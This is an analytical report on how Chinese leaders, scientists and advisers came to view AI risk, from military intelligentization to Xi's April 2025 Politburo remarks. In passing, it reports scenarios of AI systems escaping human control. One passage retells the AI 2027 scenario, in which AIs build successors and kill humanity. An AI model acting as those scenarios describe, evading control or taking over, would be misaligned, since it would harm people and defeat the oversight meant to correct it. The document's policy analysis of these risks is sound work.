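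In his October 2017 report to the party congress, better known for its passage on AI and the economy, Xi called for faster development of military intelligentization. Kania cites both this report and the officers' *Qiushi* article in her notes on the concept's origins. The article came out 14 months before the report, so Xi was most likely endorsing language that the military had developed. His call is better evidence of his interest in military AI than anything Allen offers. No one can trace the American strategic writing of those years any closer to Xi than this, and the report shows that he accepted his officers' conclusion, not that he knew of any American source for it.

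### Did fear of a race make Chinese officials want limits or speed?

In 2018 the former diplomat Fu Ying spoke publicly of AI's threat to mankind, and Allen heard similar views in private from diplomats and from scholars at military think tanks. One official worried that AI "will lower the threshold of military action", because governments may attack more readily if they don't risk their own soldiers. Others feared that two countries' AI systems could misread each other and start a conflict that neither country wanted, because there were no agreed norms for using them.

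Officials had an obvious reason to say such things to an American visitor. The CAICT white paper is more persuasive because it addressed the Chinese government, asking it to "avoid Artificial Intelligence arms races among countries". The white paper also contains the summary of Allen and Chan, so the worry may partly have come from American writing. Jack Ma, the chairman of the technology company Alibaba, shared the worry, saying in January 2019 that competition over AI could lead to war.

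At the Xiangshan Forum, Major General Ding Xiangrong of the Central Military Commission's general office said that China aimed to narrow the gap with the leading militaries by exploiting the revolution in intelligent technology. The next day Zeng Yi, an executive at the state arms maker Norinco, predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be common by 2025. He called the growing military use of AI inevitable and imagined future battlefields with "no people fighting". The military's main technical university set up two research centres for AI and unmanned systems in early 2018, and within a year they had over 200 staff between them.

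Allen does not think this makes the worried officials insincere. Countries have often lamented arms races while taking part in them. In his view, the best evidence of insincerity was a Chinese position paper at the United Nations that supported a ban on autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have prohibited almost nothing.

A military scholar whom Allen met gave another explanation for the gap between words and conduct. He supported something like arms control for AI in cybersecurity and military robotics, but he pointed out that AI is cheap, spreads easily and "cannot be monitored easily". A government that can't check whether its rival has stopped will be reluctant to stop first, even if all its leaders fear the race.

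Of the two responses to fear of a race, Chinese conduct after 2019 also points towards speed, the one that got budgets and staff. Allen, who later worked at the Pentagon, recalled in *China + AI = Military Advantage*, an interview with Schneider and Zhang (2023), that the department had proposed talks with China on reducing the risks of military AI. The Chinese "always refused". He added that the foreign ministry doesn't always speak for the military and that unofficial dialogues tended to echo the foreign ministry. Much of the concern that foreigners heard therefore came from people who had no power to limit weapons. The refusal doesn't prove that the military was indifferent to accidents, because the weaker side in a competition may fear that talks will expose its weaknesses or make them permanent.

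American fears developed in a similar way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces them to 2017, when American technology and defence circles read the Chinese plan. Chinese planners had written that plan to catch up, after studying American documents, and Americans then cited it as a reason to go faster. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was soon warning senators that regulation could make the United States fall behind Chinese companies, and the Pentagon's annual request for AI funding more than doubled between 2021 and 2024. The article argues that the story of an AI race rests partly on misreadings of China and has distorted debate in both countries.

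### Chinese reactions to American writing on superintelligence

From 2024, American writers increasingly described the AI race with China as a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extrapolated from growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms to conclude that AI could match human experts by about 2027. He thought automated researchers might then make a decade of progress in a year or less, which he called an "intelligence explosion". He expected the American government to take charge of developing superintelligence, and he wanted it to keep Chinese spies out of the laboratories and stay ahead of China.

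*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, opposed a crash American programme to build superintelligence first. According to a summary in the Czech newspaper Lidovky.cz (*Konec světa ne za sto let, ale už okolo roku 2030*), the reasoning was that if the United States tried to build a dominant superintelligence, China might launch a preventive cyberattack, and a world war could follow. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang preferred a balance like nuclear deterrence, in which each power holds back because its rival would sabotage a bid for dominance. Chinese readers had some reason to be suspicious of this advice, because only weeks earlier Wang, who ran the AI company Scale AI, had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War".

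*AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario of the next few years. In its worse ending, competition with China leads American developers to neglect safety while AI systems build their own successors. Around 2030 those successors kill humanity with a biological weapon. Of the three texts, it gives Chinese readers the strongest argument for restraint, because even the winner of the race dies.

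At least one of these works has reached the Chinese public. In August 2026 the portal Sina Finance ran a column by 余华莘, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, that retold the argument of *Situational Awareness* in plain language, from the growing computer clusters to the intelligence explosion. The columnist thought that events were broadly confirming the argument and that safety measures lagged seriously behind. The column was written for general readers and is not evidence of what the Politburo reads.

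Other Chinese writers reject the premise. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di Dongsheng describes the American pursuit of the singularity as something like a religious quest, accompanied by a fear that China will get there first. He expects the American AI "bubble" to burst and prefers China's emphasis on specialised systems that pay for themselves. He worries most about unemployment and inequality. In her introduction to the English version, the analyst Rebecca Arcesati writes that China's leaders also seem to favour practical uses, but she calls Xi's belief that AI can solve the country's problems "no less messianic" than the American one.

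Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories gave a more practical reason for their lack of alarm. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (September 2026) reported that an existential threat seemed remote to them because their models still trailed American ones by months or more. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, thought that people in American laboratories might be seeing more dangerous things. If she is right, Chinese researchers are likely to become more worried as their models improve, whatever American writing on AI they read.

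State media reported American warnings quickly that month and put them to political use. On 10 September a party-run website carried a Global Times report, based on an American original published two days earlier, about three researchers at the American company Anthropic who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translated the report in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. Four days later Chen (2026), in the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quoted Chinese experts who blamed Washington's fixation on winning and argued that no winner could escape the risks. *AI 2027* makes the same point, but the Global Times used it to criticise the United States and did not suggest that China should slow down.

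It is not known whether any of this writing reached the Chinese leaders. No published speech or readout cites *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy* or *AI 2027*, and no known adviser has claimed to have briefed Xi on them. None of these texts is known to have come as close to him as the two popular books on his shelf in 2018. The lack of public references is only weak evidence that the leaders haven't seen them, because Chinese officials also receive restricted digests of foreign writing that outsiders can't see. During the American debate of September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on the threats from AI that stressed foreign adversaries and the danger to party rule, according to Mint.

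An article that *Qiushi* published in November 2026 is the best candidate for a trace of these ideas near the top of the party. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

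The wording of the *Qiushi* article makes it uncertain whether it borrowed directly from Aschenbrenner. The Sina column translated his "intelligence explosion" literally, as *zhineng baozha* (智能爆炸), while *Qiushi* used *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), which some Chinese readers understand more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. The idea is also much older than his essay. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an intelligence explosion in 1965. The article does show that by late 2026 a party author could warn of human extinction in the Central Committee's own journal. The author could have learned of the danger from American essays, Chinese scientists or both.

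## Kissinger's 2023 visit, the scientific advisers and the 2024 Third Plenum

Henry Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State who had negotiated the opening to Mao's China, met Xi in Beijing in July 2023, at the age of 100, and may have warned him about AI. A year later the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, the meeting that sets economic and social policy for the following years, and called for a system to oversee AI safety. Judging by the documents, Chinese scientists and officials influenced this policy more than any warning from Kissinger did, because they had written down the main ideas before he arrived.

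### What Kissinger told Xi

The claim that Kissinger warned Xi about AI's catastrophic risks comes from *Is Xi an AI doomer?*, an August 2024 article in The Economist that named no source. Kissinger had died nine months earlier, and nobody who attended the meeting is known to have confirmed the claim.

*Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023), the official account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers Kissinger's many visits, US-China relations and the one-China principle, but does not mention AI. This omission is only weak evidence against the claim, because Xi has talked about AI in other meetings without his officials reporting it. In June 2023 he discussed it with Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. Chinese state media left that out, but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Xi had welcomed American companies that wanted to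 bring their AI to China.

Wang Jisi, a professor of international relations, visited Kissinger in New York on 11 October 2023 and described the conversation in a tribute that Peking University republished. Kissinger spoke fondly of meeting Xi in the same villa where Premier Zhou Enlai had received him 52 years earlier. He also proposed that the American and Chinese governments hold talks on AI, and that private institutions do the same, and he offered to coordinate the American side of the private talks. Wang does not connect the proposal with anything Kissinger had told Xi.

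The former diplomat Fu Ying shared a panel on AI with Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in Beijing in November 2019. In her essay *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, she recalls that panel and discusses Kissinger's book on AI at length, but not his last meeting with Xi.

The Economist's claim is still plausible. Kissinger had made AI one of the main subjects of his last years, and the Nixon Foundation (2025), in an article on Schmidt's work with him, describes him at 100 trying to start American–Chinese talks on limiting AI arms. He would probably have raised the subject with Xi. But there is no account of Xi's answer, which would matter more than the warning.

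### Kissinger's article and the informal talks

Kissinger's views on AI are better documented than his conversation with Xi. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) offered advice for the summit that Xi and President Biden were to hold near San Francisco that November. Kissinger wrote it with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who has written on nuclear crises since the 1970s, and they argued from nuclear history. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to win, but both also wanted to keep the bomb away from other countries and terrorists, and to avoid a war that neither would survive, so they agreed on limits. In 2023 only the United States and China could train the most advanced AI models, which gave them "a narrow window of opportunity" to agree on limits for AI.

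Kissinger and Allison did not think governments could simply copy the nuclear treaties, because private companies lead the development of AI. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI is software, and its use is hard to observe. AI also advances too fast for negotiations that take decades. They dismissed proposals to pause or abolish AI because no great power had ever given up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival.

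They themselves proposed only that Biden and Xi discuss the risks in private, with advice from a joint group of scientists. Each leader would tell the other how he judged the risks, what he was doing to prevent catastrophic uses and how he was keeping his country's companies from exporting risks. Kissinger and Allison wrote that they had discussed the idea with "key scientists in both governments", and they did not claim that Xi had encouraged it.

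At the November summit, the two sides agreed to hold official talks about AI. Wang gives Kissinger and Allison part of the credit, but he was writing a tribute, and the idea had other supporters. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua University had been holding unofficial talks on AI and national security since October 2019. They had completed 11 rounds by January 2025, according to Brookings (2025).

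After Kissinger's visit, The Economist reported, American technology executives and former officials met Chinese counterparts in a series nicknamed the Kissinger Dialogues, partly to discuss how to protect the world from AI. It did not name the participants. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes another series, in which experts close to both governments met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the first official talks in Geneva. These meetings gave Chinese experts regular access to American arguments, but whether any participant passed them on to Xi is unknown.

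A year after the article, Allison was still defending the idea of discussing AI's risks with China. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, Allison (2024) answered American strategists who thought such talks were pointless by noting that the Soviet Union had been at least as dangerous a rival. He also assumed that Xi wanted to lead in AI as much as Washington did. He didn't mention Xi showing any alarm to Kissinger, which would have been an obvious point to make to the sceptics if it had happened and he had known of it.

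### The official statements of autumn 2023

In October 2023 Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for governing AI internationally. One of them is to "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, traced this line to ethical norms that an expert committee of the science ministry issued in September 2021. The committee's wording was "ensure that AI is always under human control". The phrase had been in official use for 22 months when Kissinger landed in Beijing, so he cannot have supplied it. He might have made Xi more willing to adopt it, though nothing on record shows that he did.

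Xi's endorsement made one ministry's guidance a position of the leadership. That position is also the closest the initiative comes to addressing catastrophic risk. The initiative does not describe how people might lose control of AI or what would happen if they did.

A few weeks later Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, attended the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. China joined 28 other signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, which recognises the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. China's own initiative does not refer explicitly to catastrophe and includes only the vaguer principle of human control.

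Both texts are general statements that required nothing of China. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials had often worried about being excluded from international rule-making, and that signing kept China involved in it. Signing would have made sense even if nobody in Beijing feared a catastrophe.

### The scientists who warn of catastrophe

Several of China's best-known AI experts have said publicly that they fear an AI catastrophe. The most eminent is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He spent 30 years at American universities before returning to China in 2004, and some of his students now run leading AI start-ups. In 2023 he and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warned in a paper they co-wrote that unchecked AI could end in human extinction. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 he described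 AI as a new species far more powerful than people and said, "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

Xi had sent Yao a public letter a month before. The Economist described it as praise for his work on AI, while *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), described it as praise for his scientific work. Neither reports that the letter mentioned danger. Its Chinese title describes it as a reply, so Yao must have written first. The letter doesn't show that Xi agreed with Yao's warnings, but it does show that Yao had kept Xi's favour despite them, and it must have helped him in arguments with other advisers.

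Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua, has a better-documented influence on official language. He chaired the committee that issued the 2021 norms, which contained the sentence on human control that Xi adopted. He also advises the State Council from outside government and co-wrote the 2023 paper with Yao. In 2024 he led the drafting of a report by several Chinese institutions that asked governments to fund AI safety research and share the results as a public good.

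Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (not the arms executive of the same name) sits on the same committee. He thinks very advanced AI would come to see people as people see ants. He has briefed the United Nations Security Council and runs a safety institute in Beijing that appears to test Chinese models. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, also thinks AI may threaten humanity. Like Yao, he was a senior adviser to an international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio led. Zhang's standing comes from industry and science, and no party text is known to draw on his work.

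Fu Ying blames American policy for the lack of cooperation. She also disagrees with Bengio about open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. Bengio warns that releasing very capable models this way could lead to catastrophe. In a February 2025 article, Fu accepted that open-source models are easier to misuse but argued that openness makes faults easier to find. Her argument suits China, whose companies are among the main producers of such models.

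Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, has the longest record and the least settled views. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces his views to a 2015 article in which he hoped that people might merge into the evolution of a machine "superbrain", though he was unsure whether it would be an angel or a devil. He also worked on Gao Wen's 2021 paper about artificial general intelligence, which said that a system able to improve itself might set off an "intelligence explosion", with catastrophe as the default result. *Situational Awareness* used the same idea three years later.

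Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He later said that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear. His laboratory has produced little safety research, so his warnings have apparently not changed its spending.

### The advisers who put growth first

These scientists are a minority among the people who shape Chinese AI policy. According to The Economist, the science ministry and the state economic planners favoured faster development, and most security officials saw falling behind America as the bigger risk. The industry ministry was a partial exception because it told researchers to test models for threats to humans.

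In early 2024 the science minister, Yin Hejun, used an old party slogan to argue for speed, saying that development, including of AI, was China's greatest source of security. Scholars and policy advisers use a negative version, in which failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. They reason that a country with weak technology depends on others and can't protect itself, as the US export ban on ZTE showed in 2018. Because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", people who hold this view can say they put *anquan* first while opposing any rule that slows Chinese companies.

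Zhu Songchun, a party adviser who directs a state-backed programme to build artificial general intelligence, has compared the importance of this work to that of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", Mao's programme to develop nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them. The comparison would justify a large budget for Zhu's own field. In 2025 he complained that AI research was exciting on the surface and chaotic underneath, and that the fashion for large language models had pushed basic research aside.

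Economists want speed for a different reason. Ji Mo, chief China economist at the Singaporean bank DBS, argued in 2025 that growth from AI could partly offset the ageing of China's population. Some economic officials warn that too much zeal for safety would make the country less competitive. China's property slump and weak consumer spending make this a serious argument, and a leader could accept it while believing everything Yao says about the long run.

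The growth camp has at least as much access to Xi. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that rivalled leading American ones, both Premier Li Qiang and Xi soon met its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. The camp has also been able to block legislation. The government had planned a national AI law for 2024, but The Economist reported that disagreement between the two sides had quietly taken it off the agenda. On 11 July 2024, days before the plenum, the official in charge of drafting the law warned against prioritising either safety or expediency.

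### The advisers who doubt the benefits

Another group questions whether AI will bring the growth its supporters promise. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Daniel Fu, 2025) collects their views from Chinese media. Wu Xiaoying, an economist at Peking University, compares AI with the computers of the 1980s, on which companies spent heavily without any visible gain in national productivity. The research institute of Tencent, which sells AI, similarly argued that most of the growth linked to AI so far consisted of investment in AI. Xu Chenggang, an economist at Stanford, expects AI to do little for growth unless China reforms its property sector and raises consumption.

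Some of the doubts are technical. Mei Hong, a former president of China's computing society, says people take isolated successes and promise the same results everywhere. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates large models, considers them overhyped and still some way from being useful tools of production.

Others worry about economic harm. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, warns that local governments are blindly supporting new industries with tax breaks and investment, which could create the kind of overcapacity China already has in solar panels. The labour economist Cai Fang says that technological progress has no "trickle down effect" on employment, and points to workers whom industrial robots have already displaced.

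Xi made a similar point at a conference on cities in July 2025, when he observed that officials always proposed the same few projects, among them AI and computing power, and asked whether every province should be developing them. Daniel Fu takes this as a sign that party leaders increasingly recognise the dangers of unchecked AI development, but the danger Xi raised was wasted money.

The doubters might agree with Yao that China should build less hastily, but for nearly opposite reasons. Someone who thinks large models are overrated has little reason to fear that they will take over. So cuts in Chinese AI spending alone would not show that the leadership had come to fear a catastrophe. Most of the doubters' remarks also date from 2025, too late to have influenced the 2024 plenum.

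### The Third Plenum's sentence and its explanations

In July 2024 the plenum adopted a long reform decision with one clause on AI safety. The party's official English translation is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like a plan for regulation. The clause doesn't specify an agency, a deadline or a particular danger.

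The clause's position in the document gives some indication of its meaning. It is in the part on national security, under public safety, after passages on disaster relief, food and drugs, and biological hazards. The decision deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan concludes that the drafters had large-scale threats to the public in mind, not subversive chatbots. This is probably right, but the clause immediately follows one on strengthening cybersecurity. An official could reasonably read the two together and think of hacked or faulty systems rather than machines escaping control.

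The party's explanations of the clause differ. An official explainer listed risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, a list apparently taken from the State Council's 2017 plan, which contained all three. An article in People's Daily came much closer to the scientists' concerns, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and the controllability of general-purpose large models. Singer and colleagues identify its author as a senior official in Jiangsu province, so it may show how one informed official read the decision rather than what the leadership meant.

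The strongest language is in the study guide that the party prepared for its officials. According to The Economist, the guide says that China should "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety", that AI will determine "the fate of all mankind" and must therefore always be controllable, and that regulation should come before harm occurs. The study guide and Sheehan's explainer may be the same book or two companion texts. If they are the same, the line about mankind's fate appears alongside discussion of jobs and privacy, and the guide is less of a departure than the quotations suggest.

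Even so, the 2024 message was new. In 2018 the Politburo readout had only asked officials to prevent "potential risks". In the 2024 text, which was written for a domestic audience rather than to impress foreigners, the party told them that some growth was not worth the danger. The shift followed a year and a half of public warnings by Yao and others, so it is reasonable to guess that they influenced it. But the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may have influenced both the scientists and the leaders.

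### Was Xi an "AI doomer"?

The Economist called the plenum Xi's clearest signal yet that he took the concerns of "doomers" seriously. It used the word for people who believe that AI could destroy humanity if left unchecked, and who tend to want stricter rules. It based this judgment on the plenum's decision, the letter to Yao and the study guide, which Xi reportedly edited himself, though it gave no source for that report. If Xi did edit the guide, it is the best evidence of what he thought in 2024; otherwise, it shows what party staff believed he would accept.

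Some of the magazine's other evidence is weaker. It read the plenum's clause as a reference to AI's potential to endanger humans, which is only one possible reading of *anquan*. It also wrote that study sessions for party leaders had covered AI's risks in the spring of 2024. The Politburo announced no session on AI that year, so these must have been another body's sessions or unpublicised Politburo ones. The magazine's report that a state funding body had begun to offer grants for research on aligning AI with human values is more useful. This was money spent on safety, although the amount is unknown and Xi may not have been involved in the decision.

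Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a prominent critic of uncontrolled AI development, had made a bolder claim. In a CNN interview in April 2023, he reportedly said that Xi had spoken of AI as an existential threat to humanity. None of Xi's published remarks on AI before then supports this. Russell may have heard of a private remark, or he may have read too much into Xi's use of "controllable" in 2018. The closest published text is a line about the fate of mankind in the study guide, which came out more than a year later and isn't a speech by Xi.

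By the summer of 2024, Xi had led the party to adopt a text that placed AI among serious public dangers. He had probably also accepted that the state should prepare for harms worse than lost jobs and leaked data. This evidence does not justify calling him a doomer, because there was still no known statement in his own words about human extinction and no known case of his government delaying a Chinese model for fear of it.

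### CnAISDA, a safety institute for foreign partners

The scientists who warned of catastrophe got their own organisation in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted beside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its representatives presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced at the Bletchley summit. According to Singer and colleagues, those announcements made a group of well-connected Chinese experts want one too. Several of them supported the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024, a month before the plenum, so the idea cannot have come from the party's decision there.

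Rival institutions then appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, competing to run the Chinese institute, and some websites claimed to belong to it before it existed. The solution was a network that included all the contenders. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, another body under that ministry, which has done little work on AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle administration, or represent industry against the safety experts. Tsinghua is plainly the centre, since the association's address and telephone number are there.

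Singer and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. CnAISDA did not test models, though some of its members did so separately. It had no power over Chinese companies, so it could not provide the oversight system that the plenum had called for. Its website was only in English. Fu Ying wrote that it had government support, but it was unclear which department provided it. Her later essay lists it among China's contributions to international cooperation, separately from the country's domestic rules.

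The association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Both versions of the proposal it circulated in Paris mention catastrophic or existential risks from AI, but only the English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose them. The Chinese version calls for early warning without thresholds. A threshold could oblige someone to act when a model crosses it, so foreigners reading the English version see a firmer commitment than the Chinese version contains.

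Singer and colleagues nevertheless consider CnAISDA a significant victory for people who had warned about catastrophic risks for years. They believe that its leading experts are sincere, but that the government backed it mainly to have a voice in international discussions, while growth remained the priority at home. On this account, one reading of Chinese risk language is correct for the scientists and a rival reading is correct for the officials who approved their plan. They also suggest that Xi's remarks to the Politburo two months after the Paris launch may reflect the group's influence.

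## The April 2025 Politburo session

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI. No other subject in science and technology has had two sessions, according to Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025). Xi spoke mostly about chips, industry and skills, as he had in 2018, but he also gave his strongest published warning about AI up to then.

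The session's timing fits the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek better than it fits any event in AI safety. ChinaTalk's contributor reckons that party staff would have been ready in April if they began preparing in January, when DeepSeek's new model drew the leadership's attention. *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that Xi visited a Shanghai start-up centre focused on large models four days after the session.

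The announced topic was "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI. Supervision had not been in the title of the 2018 session, which was about the state of the technology and its trends. Xinhua's headline for the 2025 session mentioned self-reliance, applications and "healthy and orderly" development, but not supervision.

### What Xi told the Politburo

The official summary is available in Chinese and English in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping*. Xi's remarks come to 756 Chinese characters without the punctuation, in six paragraphs with roughly one theme each:

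| Theme, in order | Characters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI's importance, China's progress and its gaps | 188 | 25% |
| Self-reliance in chips, software and basic research | 112 | 15% |
| Industrial application, data and computing power | 124 | 16% |
| Policy support and talent | 124 | 16% |
| Risk and regulation | 96 | 13% |
| International cooperation | 112 | 15% |

The opening paragraph is mostly general. Xi praised China's progress, then admitted that basic theory and core technologies were still weak. CSET's translation leaves out the sentence with this admission. Xi also asked, in one clause, for better supervision of AI. Counting that clause with the risk paragraph would raise the share on risk and regulation to 14 per cent.

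Xi wanted China to be self-reliant in high-end chips and basic software, and to build from them a system that foreign governments could not cut off. He also wanted scientists to use AI to speed up research in every field. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, who discussed the readout in DigiChina's forum, read the passage as a direct response to American policy. The US government was then preparing rules that, in his view, would have given it a veto over where anyone could develop advanced AI.

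On applying AI, Xi listed four Chinese strengths: plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many places to use AI and a huge market. He wanted companies to lead innovation, with universities and research institutes working alongside them. According to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, China had traditionally relied on universities and state institutes for innovation, and the top leadership had never before explicitly endorsed having companies lead it.

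Xi then promised help through tax policy, intellectual property rules and government purchasing. More than half of that paragraph of his remarks is about people. He wanted AI taught at every stage of schooling, and better career support and evaluation for researchers. Talent takes up 9 per cent of his remarks, slightly less than risk.

The closing paragraph, on international cooperation, had no counterpart in 2018. Xi said that AI could be an "international public good", offered to help countries of the Global South build up their technology, and called for common rules and standards. The newsletter Sinocism called this a smart response to the American draft rules, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI computing power. ChinaTalk's contributor also saw it as a way to compete, because common standards would make Chinese AI easier to sell abroad and countries that used Chinese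 AI would have a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing.

### Zheng Nanning, the lecturer

Zheng Nanning is an engineer at Xi'an Jiaotong University, where he was president from 2003 to 2014. In 1986 he helped found the university's institute for AI and robotics, which Geopolitechs describes as China's first research institution devoted to AI. He took his doctorate at Keio University in Japan and became known for his work in computer vision, the part of AI that lets machines interpret images. He started a well-known Chinese competition for self-driving vehicles.

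Zheng has warned about AI, but in general terms. ChinaTalk quotes him calling it a double-edged sword and saying that people have used technology to "cause disasters for humanity". He wants philosophers, lawyers and other scholars outside engineering to help deal with the risks, and he asks scientists neither to exaggerate what AI can do nor to play it down. None of the remarks that ChinaTalk collects describes how people might lose control of a machine. Since 2016 he has listed giving machines self-awareness and emotions among the field's three great challenges, a goal that seems inconsistent with fearing such a loss of control.

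ChinaTalk's contributor puts Zheng and Gao Wen, the 2018 lecturer, closer to the scientists who warn of catastrophe than to those who dismiss the idea. That seems fair for Gao, whose 2021 paper was about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the evidence is weak for Zheng. Concordia AI found that he had rarely discussed large models in public, and Helen Toner of CSET, in DigiChina's forum, thought that choosing an "old-school" researcher suggested that the Politburo had no special interest in the newest systems. An expert on robots and computer vision does suit a leadership that wants AI in factories. Zheng's lecture and policy suggestions remain unpublished, so he may have told the Politburo more about danger than he has said in print.

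### The risk passage in 2018 and 2025

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The risks | "Potential" | "Unprecedented" |
| Tasks for officials | Analyse and prevent risks; study legal, ethical and social questions | Build systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies |
| Rules | Establish and improve laws, institutions and ethical principles | Speed up laws, policies, norms for using AI and ethical codes |
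| What to protect | The people's interests and national security | Not stated |
| Aim | "Secure, reliable, and controllable" AI | The same three Chinese adjectives |
| Position | Late in a paragraph on public services and policing | A paragraph of its own |

The most substantial addition is the system for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In 2018 Xi asked officials only to analyse and prevent risks, whereas planning for emergencies means accepting that prevention may fail. China did not clearly have what each part of the system requires in 2025. Monitoring requires an agency that knows what to watch, such as what new models can do or how people misuse them. Early warning requires an agreed sign of danger, and emergency response requires an official with the power to act, for instance by having a model withdrawn.

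Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing in DigiChina's forum, considered it unusual for such a high-level document to spend a whole paragraph on safety. Safety does have its own paragraph, but the passage is about as long as the 2018 one, with 74 words in CSET's English translation against 75 in DigiChina's. The rest of the readout shrank from about 1,200 words to about 700, so the share for risk rose from 6 per cent to roughly 10. The 2025 readout dropped a long section on using AI in schools, hospitals, city management and policing, but kept the warning from that section and made it more pointed.

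#### "Unprecedented" in Chinese

Much of the excitement about the readout came from the word "unprecedented", which Xi applies to both the opportunities and the risks in English translation. In Chinese, he used two expressions that differ by one character. He called the opportunities *qiansuo weiyou* (前所未有), meaning that nothing like them has existed before, and the risks *qiansuo weiyu* (前所未遇), meaning that nobody has encountered them before.

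The drafters may have wanted to avoid repeating themselves. Still, the English word suggests that the risks are very large, while the Chinese one stresses that they are unfamiliar. Officials have no procedure for a risk they have never met, which fits the request for monitoring and early warning in the next sentence. An AI system that escapes human control would count as a risk of this kind, but so would a new type of fraud. Wagner and Zhou were probably right that the leadership had not described AI risks in this way before. But the Chinese gives less support than the English to the further conclusion that Xi now thought the risks enormous.

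### Why specialists disagreed

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment gave the strongest interpretation in DigiChina's forum, calling the passage Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and taking the specific measures as a sign that regulation was imminent. Geopolitechs also expected tighter rules.

Toner was struck by how little had changed since 2018. The field had since produced large language models, systems that reason step by step and agents that carry out tasks by themselves, but in the readout Xi mentioned none of these, nor AGI or superintelligence.

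Singer and Toner can both be right, because Singer compared Xi's speech with Xi's own past statements and Toner compared it with the state of the technology. Wagner and Zhou took a middle position, arguing that the speech amplified China's existing position on safety without redirecting it. They thought it plausible that the session had discussed the most advanced systems, but nobody could confirm it.

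Others barely discussed AI safety. Triolo concluded that the leadership saw falling behind as an existential threat and summed up its attitude as "game on for AI supremacy". Sinocism's highlights covered bad news for the American chipmaker Nvidia, good news for its Chinese rival Huawei, and the faster spread of AI through the economy, but omitted the risk paragraph. "Controllability" is one of the three terms that foreigners associate with AI safety. Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, linked it to outside pressures such as American chip restrictions, which would mean the term was largely about supply chains.

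The specialists also disagreed about whether Xi wanted AGI. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought that China meant to win by adopting AI widely and was not racing towards AGI. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought that officials would tacitly support AGI if it was useful and had basic safety mechanisms. The readout doesn't settle the question, because Xi did not set AGI as a goal but asked for computing power that would serve either AGI or wide adoption.

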